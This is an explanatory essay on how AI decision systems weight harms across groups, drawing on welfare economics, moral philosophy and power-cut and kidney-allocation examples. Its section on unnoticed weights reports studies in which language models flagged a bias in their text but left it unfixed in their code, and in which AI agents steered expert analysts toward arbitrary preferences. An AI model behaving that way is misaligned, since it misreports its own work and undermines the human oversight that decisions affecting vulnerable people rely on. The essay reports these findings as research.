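# Should political or economic weight influence how AI systems trade off harms across groups?

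## What a harm weight is and where it sits in an AI system

Some decisions leave somebody worse off whichever way they go. A hospital with one free bed and two patients who need it has to turn one away. A city that reroutes lorries moves the noise from one street's residents to another's, and an electricity grid that runs short has to disconnect someone. An AI system that makes or recommends such a decision needs a way to compare the harms to each group. That comparison gives each group's harm some weight, even if nobody wrote the weight down. The question is whether that weight may depend on how many people are in the group, how much money they have or bring in, or how much political pressure they can apply.

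Economists were asking a version of this question long before computers existed. Welfare economics, which studies how to measure well-being across a society and decide how to distribute it, took its formal shape between about 1880 and 1920 and supplies most of the vocabulary. With AI, the issue starts with whose goals a system serves. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation model raises engagement on a social network, as its developer wanted, but also increases political polarisation, and the developer carries on after finding out. Such a system gives harm to outsiders zero weight unless its operator cares about them.

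### Harm, groups and weights

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines harm broadly to include physical, psychological and any other consequential damage to individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. Measuring the amount of harm requires a point of comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adopts the common philosophical account, on which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it.

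Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm instead from a default level of well-being. Harm is, roughly, how far a decision leaves someone below the default, or below the best she could otherwise have had if that is lower than the default. Their example is a waiter who expects a 20% tip on a $100 bill. A customer with $30 who tips $20 does no harm, although she could have tipped $30. A customer with only $5 who tips $1 does $4 of harm, not $19. The choice of default matters a lot. If the default for a sick patient is whatever happens without treatment, then a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which Beckers and colleagues rightly regard as absurd. The default is easier to choose for a power cut, since people expect the lights to stay on.

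A group here is any set of people that a system, or someone looking at its results, can tell apart from other people. It may be an ethnic group, the residents of one mixed middle-class neighbourhood in the path of a new road, or even a single person.

A harm weight is the number by which a system multiplies a person's or group's harm when it compares options. The standard way to write this is

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

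where uᵢ is what an option does to person i's well-being (so harm enters as a negative number), wᵢ is that person's weight, and W is the score of the option. The system picks the option with the highest W. This is one kind of social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's gains and losses into one score for ranking options. There are others, including a rule that scores each option by its worst-off person alone. Adding things up also assumes that one person's unit of harm is the same size as another's, and people can dispute that.

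Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, uses the same weighted sum for small policy changes, and interprets the ratio between two people's weights as how much a unit of gain for one counts relative to a unit of gain for the other.

A developer who leaves the weights out is still choosing weights, because every wᵢ then equals 1. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) makes this point about accuracy, the share of predictions that a model gets right. Read as a social welfare function, accuracy gives each person one point for a correct prediction and none for a wrong one, and weights everyone equally. A correct diagnosis earns the same point for someone who would die if it were missed as for someone who would only need a second appointment.

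Leaving the weights out means choosing equal weights for whatever the data measure. If the data measure harm, the result is equal consideration, the principle that equal harms count equally, whoever suffers them. Equal weights on money do not follow this principle. Kasy notes that some work in law and economics simply adds up euros, so that one more euro for a billionaire counts as much as one more for a starving person. Before any weighting, someone must also decide who is included in the sum. Foreigners, future generations and animals are often left out, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

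### Four places a weight can sit

A harm weight is most visible in the objective, the quantity that a system maximises or minimises, or in the loss, the penalty that training reduces. For example, a delivery firm's route planner might minimise total minutes of delay but count each minute for a subscriber as three. Everyone else then has a third of a subscriber's weight, and anyone who can read the code can see it. Weights are a little harder to see in a sum that doesn't state them. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024), on deciding whom a grid should disconnect, includes total unserved electricity demand in its objective, alongside limits on how unevenly the cuts may fall. Because this term adds up units of demand, a household that uses twice as much power counts twice as much in it.

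A weight can also sit in the data, especially in the proxy target, the measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of the thing that matters. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of schools using graduation as a proxy for academic success and hospitals using readmission as a proxy for quality of care. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a company that wants software to find good employees but has no record of who is "good", so it uses "rarely late" instead. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, the software will mark them down even where they outperform their colleagues at everything else. Although nobody set a weight, the measure counts no loss when the company turns away an excellent worker with a long commute, so the harm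 to that worker in effect has a weight of zero.

The decision threshold is the probability at which a system acts on a prediction, and it determines which errors the system tolerates and for whom. Suppose a school's software estimates the probability p that a pupil copied an essay. If a false accusation does harm F and a missed cheat does harm M, flagging the essay has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and letting it through has an expected harm of pM. Flagging is less harmful on average once p passes F/(F + M). Now suppose the school flags evening pupils at 0.5 and day pupils at 0.9. The first threshold makes sense if F equals M, and the second if F is nine times M. If a missed cheat is equally harmful in both groups, the school is treating a false accusation against a day pupil as nine times as bad as one against an evening pupil.

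Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, use the same arithmetic for donated kidneys. In the United States, organisations offer each kidney to patients in priority order, but some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them. Sending a kidney out of sequence may save it, but it passes over patients higher on the list. Pollack and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the list and a penalty of β for bypassing the list needlessly. If p is the chance that a patient accepts within the first hundred offers, the kidney should stay on the list when p is at least 1/(1 + β). They choose β = 0.5, which sets the threshold at two thirds and treats risking a kidney as twice as bad as a needless bypass. The two errors harm different patients, so β works as a harm weight between them.

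Many developers never set a harm weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that judging a model by accuracy amounts to treating false positives and false negatives as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. The paper's survey of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, with a share above 50%.

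Finally, a weight can sit outside the model, in exemptions and extra review. For example, a council might use cameras to fine the owner of every car that stops in a bus lane, but send cases involving its own staff's cars to a clerk who can cancel the fine. The model and the threshold are the same for everyone, but a wrongful fine is much less likely to stand if the car belongs to a member of staff. A complete exemption works like an unlimited weight, because no amount of harm to others can override the exemption.

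A system can select cases for extra review by uncertainty instead of status. The kidney system defers a case when its uncertainty is large enough to change the best action, which happened for 6.5% of kidneys in the test. In practice a person would review these cases, but in the study a more complex model did. A rule like this probably still sends more cases to review from groups with sparse records, so it is worth checking which groups the deferred cases come from.

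The same harm weight can have different effects depending on where it is applied. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) examined chest X-ray classification in which missing a case of pneumonia counted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. One version of the model had this weight in its training loss. The other trained on an ordinary loss, and the researchers applied the weight to its predictions afterwards. The second version had a lower weighted loss at every stage of training and in every run, and the results were similar on a standard image-classification benchmark.

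Their explanation is that the heavy weight pushes all predictions towards pneumonia. Learning to tell a fairly likely case from a very likely one then hardly reduces the penalty. Two applications are limited evidence, but they suggest that a developer with a good reason to protect some group may serve it better by applying the weight at the decision rather than in training.

### Size, economic value and political power

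A group's size, economic weight and political weight can differ, though they are easy to confuse because a large group is often rich in total and hard for politicians to ignore. A city's bus passengers may far outnumber the people who use its business airport, while the airport's users spend much more per head. A taxi drivers' association smaller than either group may be the only one of the three that can block the main road.

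Group size, economic value and political power also enter the formula differently. A group of ten thousand people adds ten thousand terms to the sum, so its total can be large while each person's weight stays at 1. This is different from giving each member a higher weight because the group is large. Economic value enters when a system measures harm in money, or raises someone's weight for what they would pay, earn or produce. Political power has no term of its own. It influences the people who write the objective, choose the data, set the threshold or grant the exemption, and this influence may leave no trace in the code. One can also work backwards from a society's actual policies to the weights that would justify them. Kasy treats these weights as a measure of "effective social power".

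### Weights that nobody noticed

Some weights are deliberate. The delivery firm knows that it favours subscribers and can defend or abandon that choice. Other weights are by-products of decisions about something else.

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. They mostly made do with the data they had, and would swap one target for another if the first proved too hard to predict. They balanced validity, meaning whether the target captures what it should, against simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources available. A different target can put different people at the top of the list, even if nobody involved holds a view about whose harm matters more.

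AI systems now make some of these choices themselves. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked eleven language models to write risk-prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. The recorded outcomes were misleading because past decisions had shaped them. Suppose one type of family has a 40% chance of another abuse report without help and 10% with it, a second type has a 25% chance either way, and the agency has always helped the first. A model trained on the raw records rates the first type at 10% and the second at 25%, so the first type drops down the priority list and loses the help that was keeping its children safe.

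Without guidance in the prompt, none of the six older models avoided the trap in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models avoided it in 23% of child-welfare answers, 2% of healthcare answers, and 78% of employment answers. With full instructions, the rate rose to 99–100%. In 57% of the newer models' unguided child-welfare answers, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it.

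A human reviewer may not catch this. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by the AI company Anthropic in which experimenters gave each AI agent arbitrary preferences about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting. The expert analysts working with the agents followed those preferences in 86% of choices.

### A power cut in one of two districts

Grid operators occasionally have to disconnect customers to keep supply and demand in balance, because an imbalance could cause a collapse that spreads. According to *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024), they have traditionally chosen whom to disconnect based on technical priorities such as stability and on the importance of the load, with little systematic attention to equity. Suppose an AI system must choose which of two districts, North or South, to disconnect, and that people in South suffer more from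 a cut, say because their homes are badly insulated and few have a backup battery.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Harm per person if the power goes off | 2 units | 6 units |
| Income per person | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Total harm with equal weights | 20,000 | 24,000 |

Treating everyone within a district as suffering equally is a simplification. Real power cuts usually hit whole areas of a grid, and *Fairly Wired* (2025) notes that they are often unfair between households.

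With equal weights, the system cuts off North because that causes 20,000 units of harm, while cutting off South would cause 24,000. Income does not affect the choice. A system that counted disconnected customers instead of harm would also have no weights written into it, but it would cut off South because that disconnects 4,000 customers rather than 10,000.

Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average across everyone by more than a set margin. Here that would strengthen the case for cutting off North. Doing so would put the average harm to North's residents about 0.6 units above the average for the two districts combined, compared with about 4.3 units for South's residents if South were cut off.

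A fairly small difference in weights would change the equal-weight result, though. North loses its power only as long as 20,000 times its weight is less than 24,000 times South's, so the blackout moves to South once a North resident's harm counts for more than 1.2 times a South resident's.

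## Equal consideration of interests and what it permits

A grid operator who counted each resident of the richer North district 1.3 times would keep the lights on there without making any arithmetic mistake. If the operator has done something wrong, the reason has to be a moral one. Moral philosophers have offered such a reason, the principle of equal consideration of interests, for about two centuries.

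John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Mill thought this followed from the view that happiness is what is good, since equal amounts of happiness are then equally good, whoever feels them. That argument may satisfy a utilitarian, but other people need a different reason to accept the dictum.

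The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, looked for principles that anyone would find self-evident on reflection. One is that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. Their natures or circumstances must differ in a way that gives a reasonable ground for the different treatment. Sidgwick admitted that this settles little, since it only puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat people differently. A more demanding principle of his is that, from the point of view "of the Universe", one individual's good is no more important than another's, unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case.

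The phrase "equal consideration of interests" comes from Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* (1979). *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality* quotes the book's definition of the principle, which is to give equal weight to the like interests of everyone our actions affect. Singer presents this as a moral principle, not a claim that people are alike, so the fact that one group is cleverer, healthier or more productive than another is no objection to it.

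### Swapping two people

Welfare economists express the principle as a condition called anonymity, or symmetry. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, use it as an axiom for judging automated decisions. An option's score may depend on how much benefit people get, but not on who gets which amount. A rule for ranking options fails this condition if swapping what happens to two people, while leaving everything else about them unchanged, can change an option's place in the ranking.

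A weighted sum passes the test only if its weights are equal. Suppose an option reduces person 1's well-being by five units and leaves person 2's unchanged. Its score is −5w₁. After the swap it is −5w₂, and the two scores are the same only if w₁ = w₂.

It matters that everything else stays fixed when two people's harms are swapped. A rule that multiplies each person's harm by their income doesn't name anyone, so a defender could say that it treats similar people similarly, as Sidgwick's weaker principle requires. The ranking would stay the same if the two people swapped incomes along with harms, so the rule fails only when they swap harms and keep their own incomes.

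Suppose a new tram line will wake either a surgeon who earns $400,000 or a cleaner who earns $25,000, depending on its route, and that each would lose the same sleep and suffer equally from it. An anonymous rule has to rank the two routes equally. It can still use income as evidence of how large a harm is, since a $500 fine probably hurts the cleaner more than the surgeon.

The same applies to votes. Suppose a flood-control system must release water onto one of two similar villages, and it spares the one whose voters decide elections. If the flood damage were exchanged and the electoral map stayed the same, the system's choice would change. The same would happen if it spared a village because that village employs a lobbyist. The lobbyist may provide accurate information about the damage, but if that raises the system's estimate for one village, it should also raise the estimate for similar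 villages without a lobbyist.

Anonymity doesn't determine whether many small harms can outweigh one large one. A rule that adds up harms and a rule based only on the worst-off person both satisfy anonymity.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add harms up at all? The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for doing so in 1955. Imagine an official choosing between policies with uncertain results, so that each policy is a lottery over outcomes. Harsanyi's argument has three premises:

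1. Each person affected ranks lotteries by expected utility. That is, one can give each outcome a number for that person, multiply it by its probability, add up, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher total.
2. The official, ranking lotteries on everyone's behalf, also does so by expected utility.
3. If everyone affected is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the official. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the official prefers it too. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

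Write each lottery as a list of expected utilities, one per person. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries with the same list must get the same score from the official, so the score depends on nothing except the list. Now suppose the official tosses a coin to decide between lottery P and lottery Q. Each person's expected utility from the toss is halfway between what P and Q would give them, by the first premise. The official's score for the toss is also halfway between the scores of P and Q, by the second. The same holds for a biased coin, with "halfway" replaced by the coin's odds. So as one moves in a straight line from one list to another, the score moves in a straight line as well. A function that does this everywhere has the form

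W = c + Σ wᵢuᵢ

where c is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The second half of the Pareto condition allows every weight to be positive.

This result is striking because the premises don't assume addition. But they also don't fix the sizes of the weights. Suppose an official uses W = 10u₁ + u₂, where person 1 is a landowner and person 2 is a tenant. The official ranks lotteries by expected utility and goes along with both people whenever they agree. This satisfies every premise, even though the landowner's utility counts ten times as much as the tenant's.

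Expected-utility theory lets us choose the unit for each person's utility freely, much as we can choose Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we measure the landowner's utility in units a tenth as large, all his numbers become ten times bigger and the official's weights become 1 and 1, but every decision stays the same. Equal weights therefore mean something only if a unit stands for the same amount of well-being in everybody, and the theorem doesn't provide such a unit either.

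So equal weights need a common scale and, on that scale, anonymity. Harsanyi had already proposed in 1953 that we bring in impartiality by judging a policy as if we had an equal chance of being each of the people it affects. The equal chance is what makes the judgment impartial, since someone who imagined a ten in eleven chance of being the landowner would again weight the landowner's interests ten to one.

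One can also keep anonymity and reject the theorem. Suppose two equally ill patients need the last hospital bed. Under anonymity, giving it to either patient is equally good. The second premise then implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply picking one, although many people feel that the coin is fairer because it gives both patients a chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. In related work on algorithms, AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and makes a case for some randomness in automated decisions. A person who finds this convincing has a reason to doubt that a sum captures everything about fairness, but this does not give them a reason to favour landowners.

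### Unequal treatment that passes the test

Equal consideration doesn't mean giving everyone the same thing. Singer writes in *All Animals are Equal* that "equal consideration for different beings may lead to different treatment". In the simple case of the power cut, South kept its electricity because a cut would have done each of its residents three times as much harm.

Weighing harms by severity alone can have uncomfortable results, as Singer shows with an example in *Practical Ethics*. After an earthquake, one victim has already lost a leg and may now lose a toe from the other foot. Another victim may lose a leg, and there are medical supplies for only one of them. Losing a leg is a greater harm than losing a toe, so equal consideration favours treating the second victim, and the first, who was already worse off, ends up even worse off. In *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality*, the philosopher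 Ingmar Persson objects that the principle can favour the better off in this way.

One response is to give priority to the worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of people's well-being instead of well-being itself. Suppose one person's well-being is 100 and another's is 25. A loss of 9 units lowers the first person's square root from 10 to about 9.54 and the second's from 5 to 4. The same loss therefore lowers the total a little over twice as much when it falls on the person who has less.

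Giving extra weight to harms suffered by the worse-off person does break the principle that equal harms count equally, if the principle is taken literally. But it passes the anonymity test, because the extra weight depends on a person's position and not on who they are. If the two people changed places, the other one would get priority. This differs from a weight based on income or influence, which stays with the same person however badly off anyone else becomes.

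How much priority to give the worse off is a separate choice. Heidari and colleagues compare a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Their measures rank the unequal result higher because four people gain noticeably and one loses only 0.02. A rule based only on the worst-off person's benefit would select 0.8 for everyone. Both rules are anonymous, so an objection to either needs grounds other than anonymity.

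Usefulness to other people can also justify unequal treatment. Suppose a nurse and an accountant have the same dangerous infection and there is one dose of a drug. If the nurse recovers this week, she will save three other patients who would otherwise die. Treating her would save four lives rather than one, with each life counted equally. The nurse falls under Sidgwick's exception for cases where more good is likely to result, and so would the accountant if only he could repair the ward's oxygen supply.

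### When usefulness becomes rank

The argument for giving the nurse priority depends on facts that can change. If there are no other patients, or if she will take months to recover, she and the accountant have equal claims to the drug. One can check whether the priority has become a reward for being a nurse by identifying the people it is supposed to save, removing them from the example, and seeing whether the priority remains.

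An automated system can easily slip from one to the other, because it rarely has data on who will save whom and uses a job code instead. A hospital that gives priority to everyone on its payroll will include accounts staff who work from home and leave out an agency cleaner the ward needs in order to open. The code is a proxy target in the sense used earlier. It may be good enough for one week of an epidemic but quite wrong for ordinary appointments a year later, when no shortage of nurses threatens anyone.

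A system also starts to treat usefulness as rank when it counts the same benefit twice. If the three patients are already in the sum, the nurse's own harm should still have a weight of 1. Raising it to 4 because she saves them counts them twice and gives her a personal bonus. The lives that someone's work will save are also different from that person's general worth to society, which brings in earnings, status and respectability and needs its own discussion.

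Even accurate priorities may do harm by signaling to people how they rank. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, distinguishes the equal distribution of goods from people relating to each other as equals, and argues that most work on fair machine learning looks only at distribution. Looking only at distribution cannot explain what is wrong with a system that reinforces a hierarchy of superior and inferior groups through stereotypes or erasure. In the nurse's case, this suggests that a temporary rule with a stated medical reason is more defensible than a permanent class of "essential" citizens, even if both would give the drug to the same person today.

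### Special obligations

Most people would think badly of a doctor who left her own patient to treat someone across town who was slightly sicker. States pay pensions to their own citizens, and firms owe refunds to their own customers. If these judgments and practices are right, equal consideration may be wrong, and a promise, a contract or shared citizenship may make some people's harms count for more to a particular agent.

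Sidgwick answered that even someone aiming at the good of everyone ought in practice to look mainly after a limited number of people, generally in proportion to how closely connected they are. Presumably we know more about people close to us and can do more for them. On this view, partiality is a division of labour. This fits the doctor's case quite well, since patients as a whole are better off when each has a doctor who will not leave them.

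But that explanation is incomplete. A promise seems to bind even when breaking it would do slightly more good, and parents don't usually look after their children in order to increase universal welfare. So it is fairer to the objection to suppose that special obligations are real and basic, and then see whether they require unequal weights.

A doctor's special duty to her patient might be described in two ways. One is to count harm to her patient five times. The other is to list things she must do for her patient but need not do for strangers, while harm to a stranger keeps its full weight. On either view, she should finish operating on her patient. The two views differ when helping the patient means hurting someone else. If harm to her patient counts five times, she should impose four units of harm on a stranger to spare her patient one. She should, for example, take a stranger's inhaler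 to ease her patient's mild wheeze, which hardly anyone believes a doctor may do.

The other relationships look similar. A state may build hospitals for its citizens before it builds them abroad, but it may not flood a neighbouring country's farms to keep slightly less valuable farms dry at home. The delivery firm that counts a subscriber's minute as three can tell its other customers that they paid for a slower service, but it can't say that to a pedestrian whom its drivers injure while hurrying to a subscriber. In these cases the special obligation limits the agent's duty to help outsiders but not its duty to avoid harming them.

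Allocating scarce help is a harder case. A state with a limited stock of vaccine will usually offer it to healthy young citizens before frail old foreigners, and many people think it should. But if an AI system treats the state's duty to its citizens as an absolute constraint, the smallest risk to a citizen outranks any risk to anyone else, so citizens' interests get unlimited weight, just as they would under an exemption. A limited duty seems better. Citizens would receive what the state owes them, and any remaining doses would go wherever they prevent the most harm. Equal consideration doesn't settle how much the state owes its citizens, and people can reasonably disagree about it.

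Special obligations don't justify favoring one person over another when both stand in the same relation to the agent. North and South are customers of the same grid, and two patients on a ward are both in the hospital's care. A benefits agency owes the same duty to every claimant, however many votes or lawyers they have.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the private goals of a person or organisation are not enough to justify using an AI system in courts, welfare, credit and similar institutions. Because these institutions shape people's life chances so deeply, there must be a public rationale that people with different moral beliefs could accept. A private supplier could hardly meet this standard by replying that its customer is the agency and not the claimants. The same is true of a company that sells risk scores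 to courts and points out that defendants don't pay for them.

### Choosing without knowing your place

One way to look for such a rationale is to see what people choose when they cannot favour themselves. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people pick the principles for their society without knowing their own position in it. Rawls predicted that they would protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall return.

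Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested this in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 people, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, although participants in most of the studies believed the bots were human.

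Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could help the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richer fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs before they chose, while those behind the veil learned it afterwards.

| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil against not |
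|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" only | No significant effect |

If 40% of people helped the worst-off when they knew their own position, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that the veil raised this to about 63%, not that it made people 2.6 times as likely to help. The two large studies are the better guide to the size of the effect because the first study's 95% confidence interval was wide, running from 2.7 to 37.6.

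The researchers then randomly assigned everyone a new position and asked which principle they would choose in another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited, now stood to lose from the same choice. In this group, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Most people who had chosen to maximise and now stood to gain by switching to helping the worst-off did switch. The veil made little difference in this second group, where 29% of those who had chosen behind it kept their principle, compared with 33% of those who had known their position.

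Participants' reasons are harder to interpret. In the first study, mentioning fairness explained 51.2% of the variation in choices among people behind the veil, while attitude to risk explained 6.5%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil prompts people to think about fairness and doesn't just make them cautious. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and a person who has just told an assistant to help "the most disadvantaged" will naturally call that fair. The last study adds to this doubt, because the veil's effect on choices disappeared when the principles were presented without verbal descriptions.

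For the question of harm weights, the studies' main limitation is that participants could choose between only two principles, both of which are anonymous, meaning they ignore who the affected people are. Collecting as many trees as possible favours dense fields, regardless of who is in them. No participant could tell the assistant to serve the biggest spender or the loudest complainer, so the studies don't measure what people think of those rules. They do suggest that, once people are choosing impartially, many prefer some priority for the worst-off to the largest total. They don't show how much priority, since the choice was all or nothing. Earlier experiments that offered a guaranteed minimum combined with maximisation found support for that mixture.

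The trees were also small gains, with a top bonus of £1.50. People may choose differently when an assistant is distributing harms such as injuries or blackouts. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Laura Weidinger and Gabriel call the work a proof of concept with a relatively small online sample in the United Kingdom, and say that settling the principles would still require democratically legitimate processes.

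### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task in AI alignment is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this position into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

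They argue that two common standards for AI systems, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. Suppose a factory manager asks an assistant to schedule lorries. Night deliveries wake the neighbours, and day deliveries put schoolchildren at risk on the road. The manager intends only for the goods to arrive, and telling the assistant to be "harmless" doesn't help it decide whose harm to accept.

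Gabriel and Keeling also think that both ideas offer the wrong kind of justification, because they leave out the people the system affects. They argue that a system should follow principles that come from a fair process and can be justified publicly to people with different values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that such principles should set out the proper scope and character of each party's claims, and suggests finding them through fair social deliberation.

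If we treat interests as claims as well as terms in the weighted sum, we owe a reason to anyone whose claim loses. A neighbour who loses sleep under the chosen schedule might accept that the alternative was a serious danger to children, but "the manager's company pays more tax than you do" is a poor reason to give someone whose sleep matters as much as anyone's.

The account doesn't produce equal weights by itself, though. A fair process might choose plain addition, some priority for the worst-off, or lotteries between equal claims. The process is also fair only if its participants have equal standing. If the factory can send twelve lawyers to the deliberation and the neighbours can send nobody, the resulting principles may favour the factory without mentioning it. So no one can rely on the principles to protect equal consideration unless it also governed how they were made.

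## Group size: when numbers should count, and how training makes them count

Suppose the residents of North and South vote on which district should lose its electricity, and everyone votes to keep their own. North wins by 10,000 votes to 4,000, so South is cut off, although cutting off North would have done less total harm. Everyone had one vote, yet the result is the opposite of what equal consideration recommends, because votes don't measure how much each person stands to lose.

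Group size can matter in two ways. Harms to many people can add up, so that ten broken legs count for more than one, or the larger group can get its way simply because it is larger. Many people object to a group getting its way on size alone but assume that harms add up. But some philosophers deny that numbers should count even when everyone faces the same harm.

### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives all six an even chance, and would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

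Part of Taurek's case is that David, if he owned the drug, could take it himself without wronging the other five. Taurek thinks any other owner with no special obligations to the six may take David's side in the same way, so there can be no general duty to save the five.

The other part disputes the claim that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek has David ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, as David would, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as his. If a fire threatens six equally valuable objects, it makes sense to rescue five rather than one. Taurek thinks people are different, because a person's loss matters to us because of what it means to that person, and nobody experiences the total. Likewise, many people's mild headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

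Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David may put his own life first because it is his, but that this doesn't permit a stranger to put David's life first. I may treat my own minor pain before your agony. If such permissions transferred to other people, a doctor could treat one stranger's minor pain before another stranger's agony, which hardly anyone believes.

Parfit also thinks a sum of suffering is nothing mysterious. A person who has fifty headaches over a year suffers more than a person who has one, although she never feels all fifty at once. If we can add up pains at different times, we can add up pains in different people. Taurek had compared saving the larger group with giving priority to researchers, managers and people with high IQs. Parfit answers that we save more people because we give equal weight to saving each of them: "Each counts for one. That is why more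 count for more."

That is a little too quick, since a coin toss also treats all six people alike. The missing step is an argument that the philosopher Frances Kamm has discussed, and it needs only anonymity and the Pareto condition from the previous section:

1. Start with the outcome in which David lives and the five die. Swap David with one of the five, say Ann, so that Ann lives and everyone else dies. By anonymity this is just as good.
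2. Now let the other four live as well. This is better for four people and worse for nobody, so it is a better outcome.
3. So the outcome in which the five live and David dies is better than the one in which only David lives.

The argument doesn't involve adding up anyone's losses. Taurek can still escape it by denying that outcomes are ever simply better or worse, rather than better or worse for someone. But he also says the supposed duty to save the five rests on their deaths being a worse outcome. Parfit points out that if this is the only kind of reason for preventing things, and no outcome is ever simply worse, then we have no moral reason to prevent even an outcome that is worse for everybody, which is a strong objection to defending the coin flip this way.

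*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* holds that numbers count but that giving people a chance counts too, and suggests that it may be right to toss a coin between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001. Compared with saving the larger group, the toss would lose half a life on average, whereas in David's case it would lose two.

### A rescue ship for two ends of an island

Taurek's last example is closer to the decisions of a public system. A volcano erupts on an island with a large crowd at the north end, a handful of people at the south end, and one Coast Guard ship. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to sail north, but for a different reason. The ship belongs to everyone, and people who don't know where they will be during an eruption would all agree to a policy of saving the most. If 90 of 100 people will be at one end, and the ship can reach only one end, each person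 has a 90% chance of rescue under that policy and a 50% chance if the captain flips a coin.

This works only if people don't know where they will be. If most of them live permanently in the north, the southerners know the ship will always sail away from them, even though they have paid as much for it as anybody else. Taurek thinks they could fairly insist on an equal chance of rescue, a lower premium or some other compensation.

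Parfit agrees that charging them the full price would be unfair, but not that the remedy is to toss a coin. If David stood to lose only his umbrella and the five stood to lose their lives, it would still be unfair to make him pay for a service that always goes to the others, but nobody would toss a coin between five lives and an umbrella. Parfit's solution is for the five to pay David's share. For an electricity grid, this would mean charging less to a district that the software nearly always disconnects first, while the software continues to choose the less harmful cut.

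### Small harms to many people

Even if we accept that five deaths are worse than one, we may still doubt that enough small harms can outweigh a death. T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, gives a reason to think they cannot. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so we compare complaints one at a time, and many small complaints cannot combine to defeat a serious one.

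Taken strictly, this would also stop the five from outnumbering David. Scanlon replies that Ann's claim and David's balance each other, and that if we still toss a coin, each of the other four can complain that their life made no difference. Critics answer that this complaint depends on Ann's claim cancelling David's, so it isn't an individual one.

For unequal harms, Scanlon suggested that numbers matter if the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) turned this into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. The principle excludes every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing against it, and adds up the rest according to their strength. On this view, saving enough people from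 being permanently bedridden can take priority over saving one life, but sparing any number of people a very minor harm cannot.

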